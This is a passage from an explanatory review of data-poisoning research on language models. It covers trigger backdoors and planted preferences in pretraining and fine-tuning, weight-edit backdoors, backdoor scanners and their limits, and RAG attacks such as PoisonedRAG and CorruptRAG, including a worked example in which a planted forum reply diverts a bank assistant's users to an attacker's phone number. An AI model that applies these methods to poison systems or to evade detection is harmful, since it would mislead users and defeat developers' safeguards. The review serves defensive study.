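Pretraining planted the preference about equally well at every model size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger models. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers had only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, and a difference of one or two points could easily be noise. The decline appears at lower doses too. At 0.01%, the 65M model kept 58% of the effect and the 1.3B model kept 18%. When the preference was planted in passages without question-and-answer labels, which look most like ordinary comments, none of it remained in the 1.3B model after fine-tuning.

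The results from before fine-tuning support the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its percentage. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65M model at a dose of 0.1% and the 709M model at 0.01% were each trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poison tokens. The preference rose by 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger one, although the larger one was trained on about 11 times as much text. At a tenth of those doses, the increases were 9.5 and 11.1 points. The results therefore conflict only on what post-training removes.

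Size alone cannot explain the conflict, because the two studies overlap between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. They differ in many other respects:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6B to 4B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens at every size | about 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, growing with size |
| Poison at 0.1% | about 100 million tokens at every size | about 2.6 to 52 million tokens |
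| Poisoned text | many different documents stating one rule | 40 short passages for each pair of companies |
| What the model learns | to output one command after a trigger | to favour a company, with no trigger |
| Clean post-training | example responses, preference pairs and practice tasks | example conversations |
| Measure | command appears in any of 32 responses | which of two answers is more probable |

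The presence of a trigger may be the most important difference. Clean conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger, so post-training does not directly teach the model a different response to it. A preference lacks this protection because it affects how the model answers questions in general, which fine-tuning changes everywhere. The variety of the poison may also matter. To fill even 0.1% of the corpus, Graf and colleagues had to repeat the same 40 passages thousands of times, and a model may memorise repeated wording without forming a belief that carries over to a new conversation format. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

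The choice of measure can also change how a trend looks. Graf and colleagues' test detects a small shift in probability even if the model would never mention Citroën in an actual answer. The any-of-32 measure can turn a modest chance per response into a high success rate. But the single-response rates for the command backdoor also rise with size, from 0.7% to 10.9% and 50.9% for the file path, so the measure did not create that trend.

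Neither study provides much evidence about frontier models, the largest and most capable systems at any time. Hu and colleagues expect these models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but this extrapolates from three small models to ones orders of magnitude larger. Frontier developers also use far more post-training, and many now add a stage of training on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The effect of this added stage on poison is unknown. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, gives some support to Hu and colleagues' expectation, since larger models in that study were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, but the researchers inserted those backdoors after pretraining. The evidence so far suggests that some trigger-based backdoors may persist more strongly in larger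 models, but it gives no reason to assume the same of planted opinions.

### Poison that enters after pretraining

A backdoor added late in training is followed by less clean training that could remove it. To study this, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger paired with helpful answers. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In an earlier study they cite, Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make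 a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative.

The attacker needs a way into the post-training data, though, because developers usually select or write it themselves. An attacker might get a job with a contractor that produces example answers, or publish a useful-looking dataset and hope that a company fine-tunes on it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of such attacks less than that of poisoning the web. Some developers also train smaller agents on recordings of a stronger agent using live websites. Whoever controls one of those websites may be able to influence the recordings without access to the developer's systems.

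An attacker can also poison a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that others download and use. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tries to plant a backdoor in a coding model with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. The fine-tuning data included about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks, and the study compared the model's scores on normal coding tests before and after poisoning to see whether they would reveal the attack. An attacker who distributes such a model has complete control over its training and doesn't need to get anything past a data filter, but must either persuade someone to install the model or replace a copy that a company already trusts.

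An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes doing this to a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in the network. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that are rarely active and changed them to detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. An attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, even for models that a company has built itself. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the technique.

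## Cleaning training data and testing models for backdoors

Developers who train on web text can counter poisoning before training, by filtering or rewriting the corpus, and afterwards, by testing the model and training it further. Most already filter their text for quality, so poisoned text has to pass those filters first.

### What corpus filters measure

Deduplication deletes documents that are identical or nearly identical to others in the corpus. It would remove the extra copies if an attacker published one page thousands of times. But if the attacker plants a comment under many different articles, each page as a whole is still unique. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their simulation of the Dolma 3 pipeline, it did not change how much poison survived.

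Other filters check the form of a text. Simple rules measure its length, ratio of symbols to words and repetition. Dolma 3's English check keeps a page if a small classifier puts the probability of English above 65% and the page contains at least two very common words, such as "the". Quality classifiers typically learn from text that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages, and score how closely a new page resembles it. None of these filters checks whether the text is true. One of Graf and colleagues' test comments, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed with about 300 times the quality score required for its topic.

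Developers can use anomaly detection to find documents that differ from the rest of the corpus, for example by measuring each document's perplexity under a model they trust. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents would stand out, but Hu and colleagues' false rules in technical prose probably would not.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks whose trigger is a writing style or grammatical structure rather than a strange string. Each poisoned example can then look normal. The only sign of the attack is that the trigger appears with one kind of response across many examples, so a filter that scores documents one at a time cannot detect it.

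Graf and colleagues suggest defenses against planted comments. Developers could strip comments before training or filter them separately from the article above them. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. These measures would not stop an attacker who owns the page.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Even if it catches all the poison, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is only

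250 / (250 + 0.001 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00025

or about one in 4,000. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about eight years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean document in four million.

A developer could skip the review and delete everything the detector flags. This would remove a million clean documents, but they make up only 0.1% of the corpus, and the Dolma 3 filters already discarded more than nine in ten of the pages with comments. The loss could still matter if those documents were mainly unusual but useful text, such as poetry or code in rare programming languages.

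When a detector deletes documents automatically, the main problem is the poison it misses. If it catches 90%, 25 of the 250 documents remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expects this can plant 2,500 documents and still have 250 left. A detector that catches none of a particular kind of poison gives no protection against it, even if its false-positive rate is low.

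### Rewriting the corpus

Before training on web pages, some developers have a language model rephrase them in cleaner prose. To see how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four types in pages that had passed the quality filters. They split each page into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. They tested 257 to 310 documents of each type.

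| Type of poison | Part that had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating instructions after a trigger | exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | trigger | 6.7% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Preference for one company | the claim | 65.3% |

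Paraphrasing removes unnatural strings because they have no meaning to preserve, but it keeps about two thirds of planted claims because a faithful paraphrase is meant to preserve them. Without paraphrasing, an attacker would need to try 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. With it, the attacker would need to try about 290,000 pages for a planted claim and 16 million for gibberish. In the harmful-request examples, paraphrasing usually deleted the trigger but left the harmful answer. This would prevent that backdoor, but the remaining text could still make the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

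In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested a method that uses a language model to rewrite training examples and make them safe. For each item in a fine-tuning dataset, the software retrieves the most similar items from a collection of benign examples. It puts these in the rewriter's context window as examples to imitate, together with the original item and instructions to make it safe. The developer then trains only on the rewritten versions. The rewriter was an 8-billion-parameter model modified to refuse fewer requests.

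The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data containing five kinds of backdoor. Attack success is how often a prompt containing the trigger got a harmful response, and the table shows the average across all models and attacks. The times are for one attack on the 8B Llama model and include rewriting, training and answering the test prompts.

| Defence | Attack success | Total time |
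|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with retrieved examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Simple paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters tokens as the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

The 51% improvement over earlier defences reported in the paper's abstract is a relative reduction. The backdoors still worked nearly a third of the time, and 44.6% of the time on the 8B Llama model. Halloran and Bhatt also prove, within their model of the rewriter, that retrieved benign examples make a benign output more likely. They do not prove how much more likely, so the evidence for how well the method works comes from the experiments.

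Rewriting did not seem to harm useful training data. When the researchers rewrote a clean instruction dataset, average scores on seven benchmarks stayed about the same or rose by up to 2.4%. The method increased total time by 38.5%, but this figure may not apply to pretraining. The software rewrote the fine-tuning data once and the training runs used it five times, whereas developers often use most pretraining text only once or a few times.

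Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison without a trigger, using a dataset of 5,000 examples, 2% of which were malicious. Before fine-tuning, the 8B Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests on a standard test. Training on the poisoned data raised this rate to 72.0%, while rewriting the data before training limited it to 33.4%. Simple paraphrasing did not protect this model, and the rate was 73.3%.

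The poison in these experiments was openly harmful, so a rewriter with safety instructions could recognise it. A sentence saying that Citroën makes more comfortable cars than Renault looks harmless whether or not it is true. The false software rules that produced Hu and colleagues' command backdoor may be similarly hard to spot. Neither paper tested rewriting on poison that looks harmless.

### Reconstructing a trigger

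Ordinary capability tests don't contain a backdoor's trigger, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by using text the model has memorised.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often output examples from the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then searches these outputs for recurring pieces of text with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

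In the third step, it puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

score(x) = average over p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how strongly earlier tokens affect the processing of later ones. A is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the prompt. H is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which falls when the trigger forces a particular output. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate, and it falls when the trigger makes that answer unlikely. The candidates with the lowest scores are therefore the most likely triggers.

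Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it tests the model on 24 unrelated questions and measures whether the candidate makes the answers more alike. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five fixed-output models it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten.

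Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms among 13 models. The base-rate problem also applies to scanning a public repository. Among 100,000 models of which 100 had backdoors, a scanner with the measured 87.8% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would find 88 of the backdoors and raise 999 false alarms. Reviewing about 1,100 models is more realistic than reviewing a million documents, though, and reviewers can test the reconstructed triggers.

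The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through an online service cannot use it. It mainly targets fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers that vary with context. Users do not need to know the trigger or the exact target output, but the scanner's last step must measure a particular kind of change in behaviour. The paper's two measures cover repeated answers and insecure code, and other payloads may need their own measures.

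The training data also made detection easier than it might be in practice. Half of the examples in the fixed-output dataset were poisoned, all with the same trigger and response. Models probably memorise such data much more strongly than 250 documents scattered through a pretraining corpus. The paper does not test whether the scanner can recover a trigger when poison is that rare.

The scanner also doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses. By contrast, strings similar to the trigger did not activate Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an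 attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, in which case the scanner would lose this advantage.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a date or a situation, are harder to reconstruct. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find them using the model's internals, already knowing what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can identify the general area of a trigger. For a backdoor activated by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it produced a group of prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a place to start.

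### Scanning activations and weights

Defenders can also use a probe to check a model's internal activations for a backdoor while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which simple probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, so a randomly chosen bad case would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on generic contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. But Halloran and Bhatt cite later work showing that this kind of detection is brittle and depends heavily on the share of poisoned data.

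Such a probe can raise an alarm only when a trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before release. Being able to recognise a trigger also doesn't mean being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

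Scans of the weights work best when the developer has an unmodified copy for comparison. Microsoft researchers edited a few neurons to create a backdoor and found that advanced AI agents could spot them. According to Help Net Security, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while such an edit tends to make large changes to a small number of weight vectors. But a comparison can reveal only changes made after the reference copy was saved. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, both copies contain it.

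### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data works better on some kinds of poison than on others. It removed most of the planted preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models, but Hu and colleagues' command backdoor survived it. Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made backdoors harder to detect. A model that passes the usual tests after such training may therefore still have its backdoor.

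*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The evidence comes from particular test models, so the method may not work on other backdoors.

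Removing a backdoor should be easier once the developer knows its trigger, because they can then train the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to try to teach a poisoned model to identify and state its trigger. The model may still have another backdoor after one is found and removed.

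## How a poisoned document controls a retrieved answer

A RAG system takes much of each answer from documents it retrieves at query time, so cleaning its training data does not protect it from false documents in its reference corpus. To control an answer, an attacker who can add a document to that corpus also needs the retriever, which ranks passages, to select it for the targeted question. The model must then base its answer on that document, even if other retrieved passages correctly contradict it.

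### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, expressed these obstacles as two conditions that an attacker can work on separately. Suppose the attacker wants the system to answer question Q with a false answer R. Let D be the honest corpus, Γ the set of planted texts, and Topₖ(Q, D ∪ Γ) the k passages that score highest for Q in the combined corpus. The attack succeeds if

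LLM(Q, Topₖ(Q, D ∪ Γ)) = R

where LLM(Q, C) is the model's answer to Q when the passages C are in its context window. An attacker with many target questions tries to make this true for as large a share of them as possible.

Outsiders usually cannot test this directly, because they can neither see the whole corpus nor run the system's model. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions on each planted text P:

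retrieval condition: P ∈ Topₖ(Q, D ∪ Γ)

generation condition: LLM(Q, {P}) = R

A planted text must meet the retrieval condition to work, because a passage outside the top k never enters the context window. The generation condition only approximates real use, since it requires the model to answer R when P is the only passage, while in practice P may appear next to passages that contradict it. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside other passages. The attacker can test whether P works alone in advance, using any language model.

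One piece of text may not satisfy both conditions. A copy of the question is extremely similar to the question, so it ranks high, but it contains no answer. A convincing false statement may share few words with the question and rank too low. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

Here I is the false claim, which is meant to satisfy the generation condition, and S is text that raises the similarity score. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question as S, while one who has the retriever's weights can search for wording that scores even higher.

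### A worked example

Suppose a bank's help assistant searches the bank's official pages and a forum where customers answer each other's questions. An attacker has posted a forum reply containing the attacker's own phone number. When a customer asks which number to call about card fraud, the assistant retrieves three passages. The similarity scores in the table are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before attack | Rank after attack |
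|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply that repeats the question and gives the attacker's number | 0.92 | | 1 |
| Contact page with the bank's number | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost-card page with the bank's number | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| How to recognise card fraud | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| How to freeze a card in the app | 0.63 | 4 | 5 |
| Branch opening hours | 0.35 | 5 | 6 |

A single planted passage meets the retrieval condition if it scores higher than the k-th best honest passage, which here scores 0.71. If the false claim scored 0.68 without the question in front of it, it would rank fourth and would not reach the model. The size of the corpus matters much less than the scores of the other passages on this subject. The bank could add a million pages about mortgages without changing the result, as long as they all scored below 0.71.

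After the attack, the model reads one passage with the false number and two with the real one, and the generation condition does not determine which number it will give. But if the attacker posted three replies that all scored above 0.84, the replies would take all three places, leaving no passage with the real number.

### Five planted texts per question

PoisonedRAG's main experiments came close to this extreme. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in systems that retrieved five passages. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions, with a corpus of 2.7 million passages, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million. A language model wrote each false claim in about 30 words and tried again if a model shown only that claim did not give the target answer. Each claim took between one and three attempts on average.

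The table shows the share of target questions for which the response from Google's PaLM 2 contained the attacker's answer. The attacker had no access to the model or the retriever.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False claim only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Question and false claim | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, the retriever selected 99% of the planted claims even without the question attached. On Natural Questions, it selected 48% of them without the question and 96% with it. The full attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight models.

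In the Natural Questions test, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the result mainly shows that a model will repeat an answer that appears in nearly all its sources. An attacker also needs fewer than five texts for a majority. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 questions from the same benchmark without an attack and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

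Retrieving more passages adds more honest text to the context. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the five-text attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 retrieved passages while testing a defence. It succeeded on 67% of Natural Questions targets, 87% of HotpotQA targets and 64% of MS-MARCO targets, compared with 92%, 98% and 89% in the original experiments with GPT-3.5. The two studies differ in other details, so the extra passages may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the planted texts determined most answers while making up at most a tenth of the context.

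### Attacks with a single document

An attacker may be able to edit a corpus only once, and five similar documents are easier to notice than one. When Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on which of four GPT models answered. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98%.

The poisoned text in CorruptRAG mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. An ordinary false claim only conflicts with the accurate sources, but this text also gives the model a reason to distrust them, no matter how many there are. That may be why the attack's success rate stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from five to 30. A model cannot safely ignore every claim that older pages are wrong, because genuine corrections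 make the same claim.

One version of CorruptRAG uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite that template as fluent prose. Zhang and colleagues designed the rewritten version to also affect related questions, such as a yes-or-no question about the same fact.

Other single-document attacks make their text look reliable in different ways. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues) used a chain of apparent evidence and appeals to authority, and aimed to make one document work on more complex questions. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these ideas in a document that acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it and names institutions that supposedly agree with the new one. The ToxicRAG attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three benchmarks and four small models. In the same tests, the rewritten CorruptRAG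 succeeded on 55% to 77%, the One Shot Dominance attack on 53% to 83%, and PoisonedRAG with one text on 22% to 46%.

However, the corpora in this comparison were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages and added 100 planted documents, one for each question, so almost half the corpus was poison. Planted documents, including some meant for other questions, made up 47% of the retrieved results. ToxicRAG's success rate on Natural Questions also varied between runs with the same model, retriever and default settings, from 88% of targets in the main comparison to 71% in a later test of retrievers. That 17-point difference is larger than its lead of five to nine points over the next best attack, so it is not clear that ToxicRAG is stronger.

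The MS-MARCO test, which had 9,139 unpoisoned passages, shows that a planted document can meet the retrieval condition without meeting the generation condition. With PoisonedRAG, at least one planted document was among the top five for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 34% to 43%. With ToxicRAG, the retrieval figure was 66%, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. ToxicRAG's documents reached the model less often, but when they did, they changed the answer at least nine times out of ten. Lu and colleagues had checked the generation condition while writing ToxicRAG's documents, but not the retrieval condition.

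### Topics and trigger words

All of these attacks need a document for each target question. Other attacks target every question about a topic, or every question that contains a trigger word. The trigger works by changing how the planted passage ranks, so the model's weights do not have to contain a backdoor. For example, a passage ranks in the top k only when a question mentions a particular company.

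The attacker does not know the exact questions in advance, but can estimate what they will have in common. If a retriever scores passages by the dot product, a passage's average score over n questions equals its score against the average of their embeddings:

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · d) = ((1/n) Σ qᵢ) · d

Questions about one company have similar embeddings, so their average lies close to each of them. A passage whose embedding is near that average can rank high even for a question the attacker never thought of. The average of unrelated questions may not be close to any of them, so it is harder to write a passage that ranks high for every question.

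Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several such attacks in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. BadRAG links poisoned passages to triggers based on meaning, while GASLITE uses the retriever's gradients to rank an attacker's text highly for unseen questions about a concept. Topic-FlipRAG tries to change the stance of answers on a subject. Other attacks use passages that carry instructions instead of claims. Phantom can deliver malicious commands this way, and MutedRAG makes the system refuse to answer. An attacker can also poison the retriever's training so that it fetches certain passages when a query contains a trigger.

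Defence research has mostly focused on known questions. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 have broad targets, meaning unknown future questions or private records that the attacker discovers during the attack. Only two of the 56 defence papers and one of the 15 evaluation papers focus on such targets.

### How the design of the system changes the result

Most tests of these attacks used the simplest type of RAG system, which retrieves once and answers once. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared this design with three others on 921 questions from Natural Questions. All four used GPT-5-mini and a corpus of 2.68 million passages, with one planted document per question.

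The standard system read the ten best passages in one step. In the agentic system, the model chose its own searches and could search again before answering. The debate system, a version of the earlier MADAM-RAG design, gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies compared answers over several rounds, and another copy wrote the final answer. The recursive system collected about 2,600 passages from relevant articles, and the model wrote code to search and compare them in pieces.

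Korn tested each system with a plain false passage and with the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. The table covers all 921 questions, and its last column comes from Korn's counts of incorrect answers.

| Design | Correct without attack | Plain false passage succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds | Settles on a wrong answer under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 32.8% | 83.0% | 72.5% |
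| Agentic | 92.4% | 11.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 34.2% | 51.9% | 1.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 18.7% | 27.0% | 29.2% |

Korn's main comparison includes only questions that a system answered correctly without an attack. On those questions, CorruptRAG succeeded 81.9% of the time against the standard system, 45.5% against the debate system, 43.8% against the agentic system and 24.4% against the recursive system.

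The ranking depends on what counts as a successful attack. The debate system chose a wrong answer for only 14 questions, so most of the successful attacks against it must have produced answers that listed both possibilities without choosing, which made up 52.2% of its output under attack. If only wrong answers count, the agentic and recursive systems do equally badly, although some of the recursive system's wrong answers were not the attacker's. The debate system looks much safer by this measure, but it gave the correct answer only about 27% of the time. It also performed poorly without an attack, possibly because Korn's version differed from the original, so these figures may not apply to other debate systems.

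The results for the standard system also show how much each condition contributes. The probability of success is roughly

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(success | retrieved)

The retriever selected the plain false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of those, for an overall success rate of about 32%. CorruptRAG's passage reached the model almost every time and succeeded on 83.0%. To separate the effects of retrieval and wording, Korn looked at questions for which the system had retrieved both passages. CorruptRAG led by 32.2 points on those questions, which reflects its wording. The other 18 points of its 50.2-point overall advantage came from better retrieval.

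Wording accounted for an even larger part of CorruptRAG's advantage against the agentic system, 30.2 of 34.5 points. Searching again does not necessarily help if the model already treats the accurate sources as outdated. The agentic system repeated terms such as "outdated" or "latest data" in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the standard system. A user would then see a false answer with a plausible explanation of why other sources disagree. The wording gave no measurable advantage against the debate system. Korn suggests that the debate may remove persuasive language before the final answer.

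The attack succeeded less often against the recursive system, possibly because its method of comparing passages is better or because one false passage has less influence among 2,600 than among ten. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The recursive system was also slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for the standard one.

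### From benchmarks to live assistants

Attackers in these single-document experiments know the target question but do not need its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. An attacker can therefore succeed with a close guess at what people will ask. Changing the answers to a thousand different questions still takes about a thousand documents, unless a topic attack can cover them together.

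The benchmarks consist mainly of factual questions with short answers, which may be unusually easy targets. In Korn's experiment, the questions on which all four designs were vulnerable tended to have short answers (median 15 characters). The attack failed more often on longer answers with several parts (median 56 characters). However, GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the benchmark answers in training and could sometimes fall back on them. It could not do this for a private fact, such as a small company's phone number, so attacks on internal corpora could succeed more often than these results suggest.

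Scoring can also inflate the rates. Zou and colleagues counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a success, which gave a rate of 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, while their manual check gave 92%. The gap was larger in Korn's test of CorruptRAG on the standard system: the false answer appeared in about 92% of responses, but only 83.0% met the stricter definition of success. A response that mentions a false claim in order to reject it should not count as a success for the attacker.

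Zou and colleagues came closest to testing a live assistant, using two systems they built themselves. One was a chatbot that searched 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. The other was an agent that issued its own searches, and the success rate was lower, at 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. In both cases, the researchers added the planted texts directly to their own copy of the corpus. Zhang, Lu, Korn and their colleagues also ran their tests on private copies of public benchmarks.

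None of these experiments measures how often an attack would work on a public search assistant. A web search engine can rank pages by their site's reputation and the links to it as well as by similarity, so a new page that repeats a question might never reach the top results. Moderators may delete a false forum post before anyone asks about its subject. But an attacker on the live web can ask the assistant the target question, see whether the false answer appears and revise the page, which the attackers in these experiments could not do.

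## Filtering, voting and deciding which sources to believe

After retrieving passages and before answering, a RAG system can remove suspicious passages or limit how much any one passage affects the model. Most defences against planted documents work at this stage. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that mainly plant material in the corpus, but only four on defences that mainly protect the corpus itself.

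### Filters for planted passages

The opening that makes a PoisonedRAG text resemble the question helps it rank highly, but it also leaves traces that a filter can look for. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe a filter called RAGuard that looks for two of them. It retrieves more passages than the model needs, splits each into two parts and computes the average loss per word, f, for both. An abrupt change from one part to the other suggests that someone has joined two unrelated texts:

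difference = f(first part) − f(second part)

RAGuard also checks the odder of the two parts, in case both are odd, and how similar the passage is to the question. It measures a random sample of the corpus and sets each threshold to flag the most extreme 2.5% of values. The difference between the parts can be extreme in either direction, so the three tests have four cutoffs and together could flag up to 10% of honest texts. The similarity threshold needs particular care because retrieval already selects the passages closest to the question, so a threshold based on random passages would remove honest results too.

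Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the defended system. If x is the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives the filters, and the model reads k texts, the bound is

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓ (½ − x)² x

This bound guarantees very little. With five texts, it never exceeds about 3%, and it falls to zero when no poisoned texts remain, which is when accuracy should be highest.

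Filters of this type, like anomaly detection in training data, depend on poisoned content looking unusual. Xu and colleagues point out that many attacks on RAG now use fluent text that fits the rest of the corpus.

### The three checks in TRIS

TRIS, the defence that Munir and colleagues tested against PoisonedRAG, applies up to three checks to 50 retrieved passages. First, it computes new embeddings with a different model from the retriever's, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. Second, it compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage. One of its measures is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens the two have in common divided by the number of different tokens in both together:

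J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

TRIS discards the passage if this value, or the overlap in pairs or triples of tokens, exceeds 0.8. In the third check, a language model answers the question without any documents, then judges whether each passage contradicts its answer. The check drops a passage only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a genuine update, and keeps it if the model's judgment is uncertain.

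The recommended setting runs the slow third check only when the first two disagree. The table shows results for this setting on 100 questions per benchmark, under the same five-text attack as in the previous section.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers without attack or defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |
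| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

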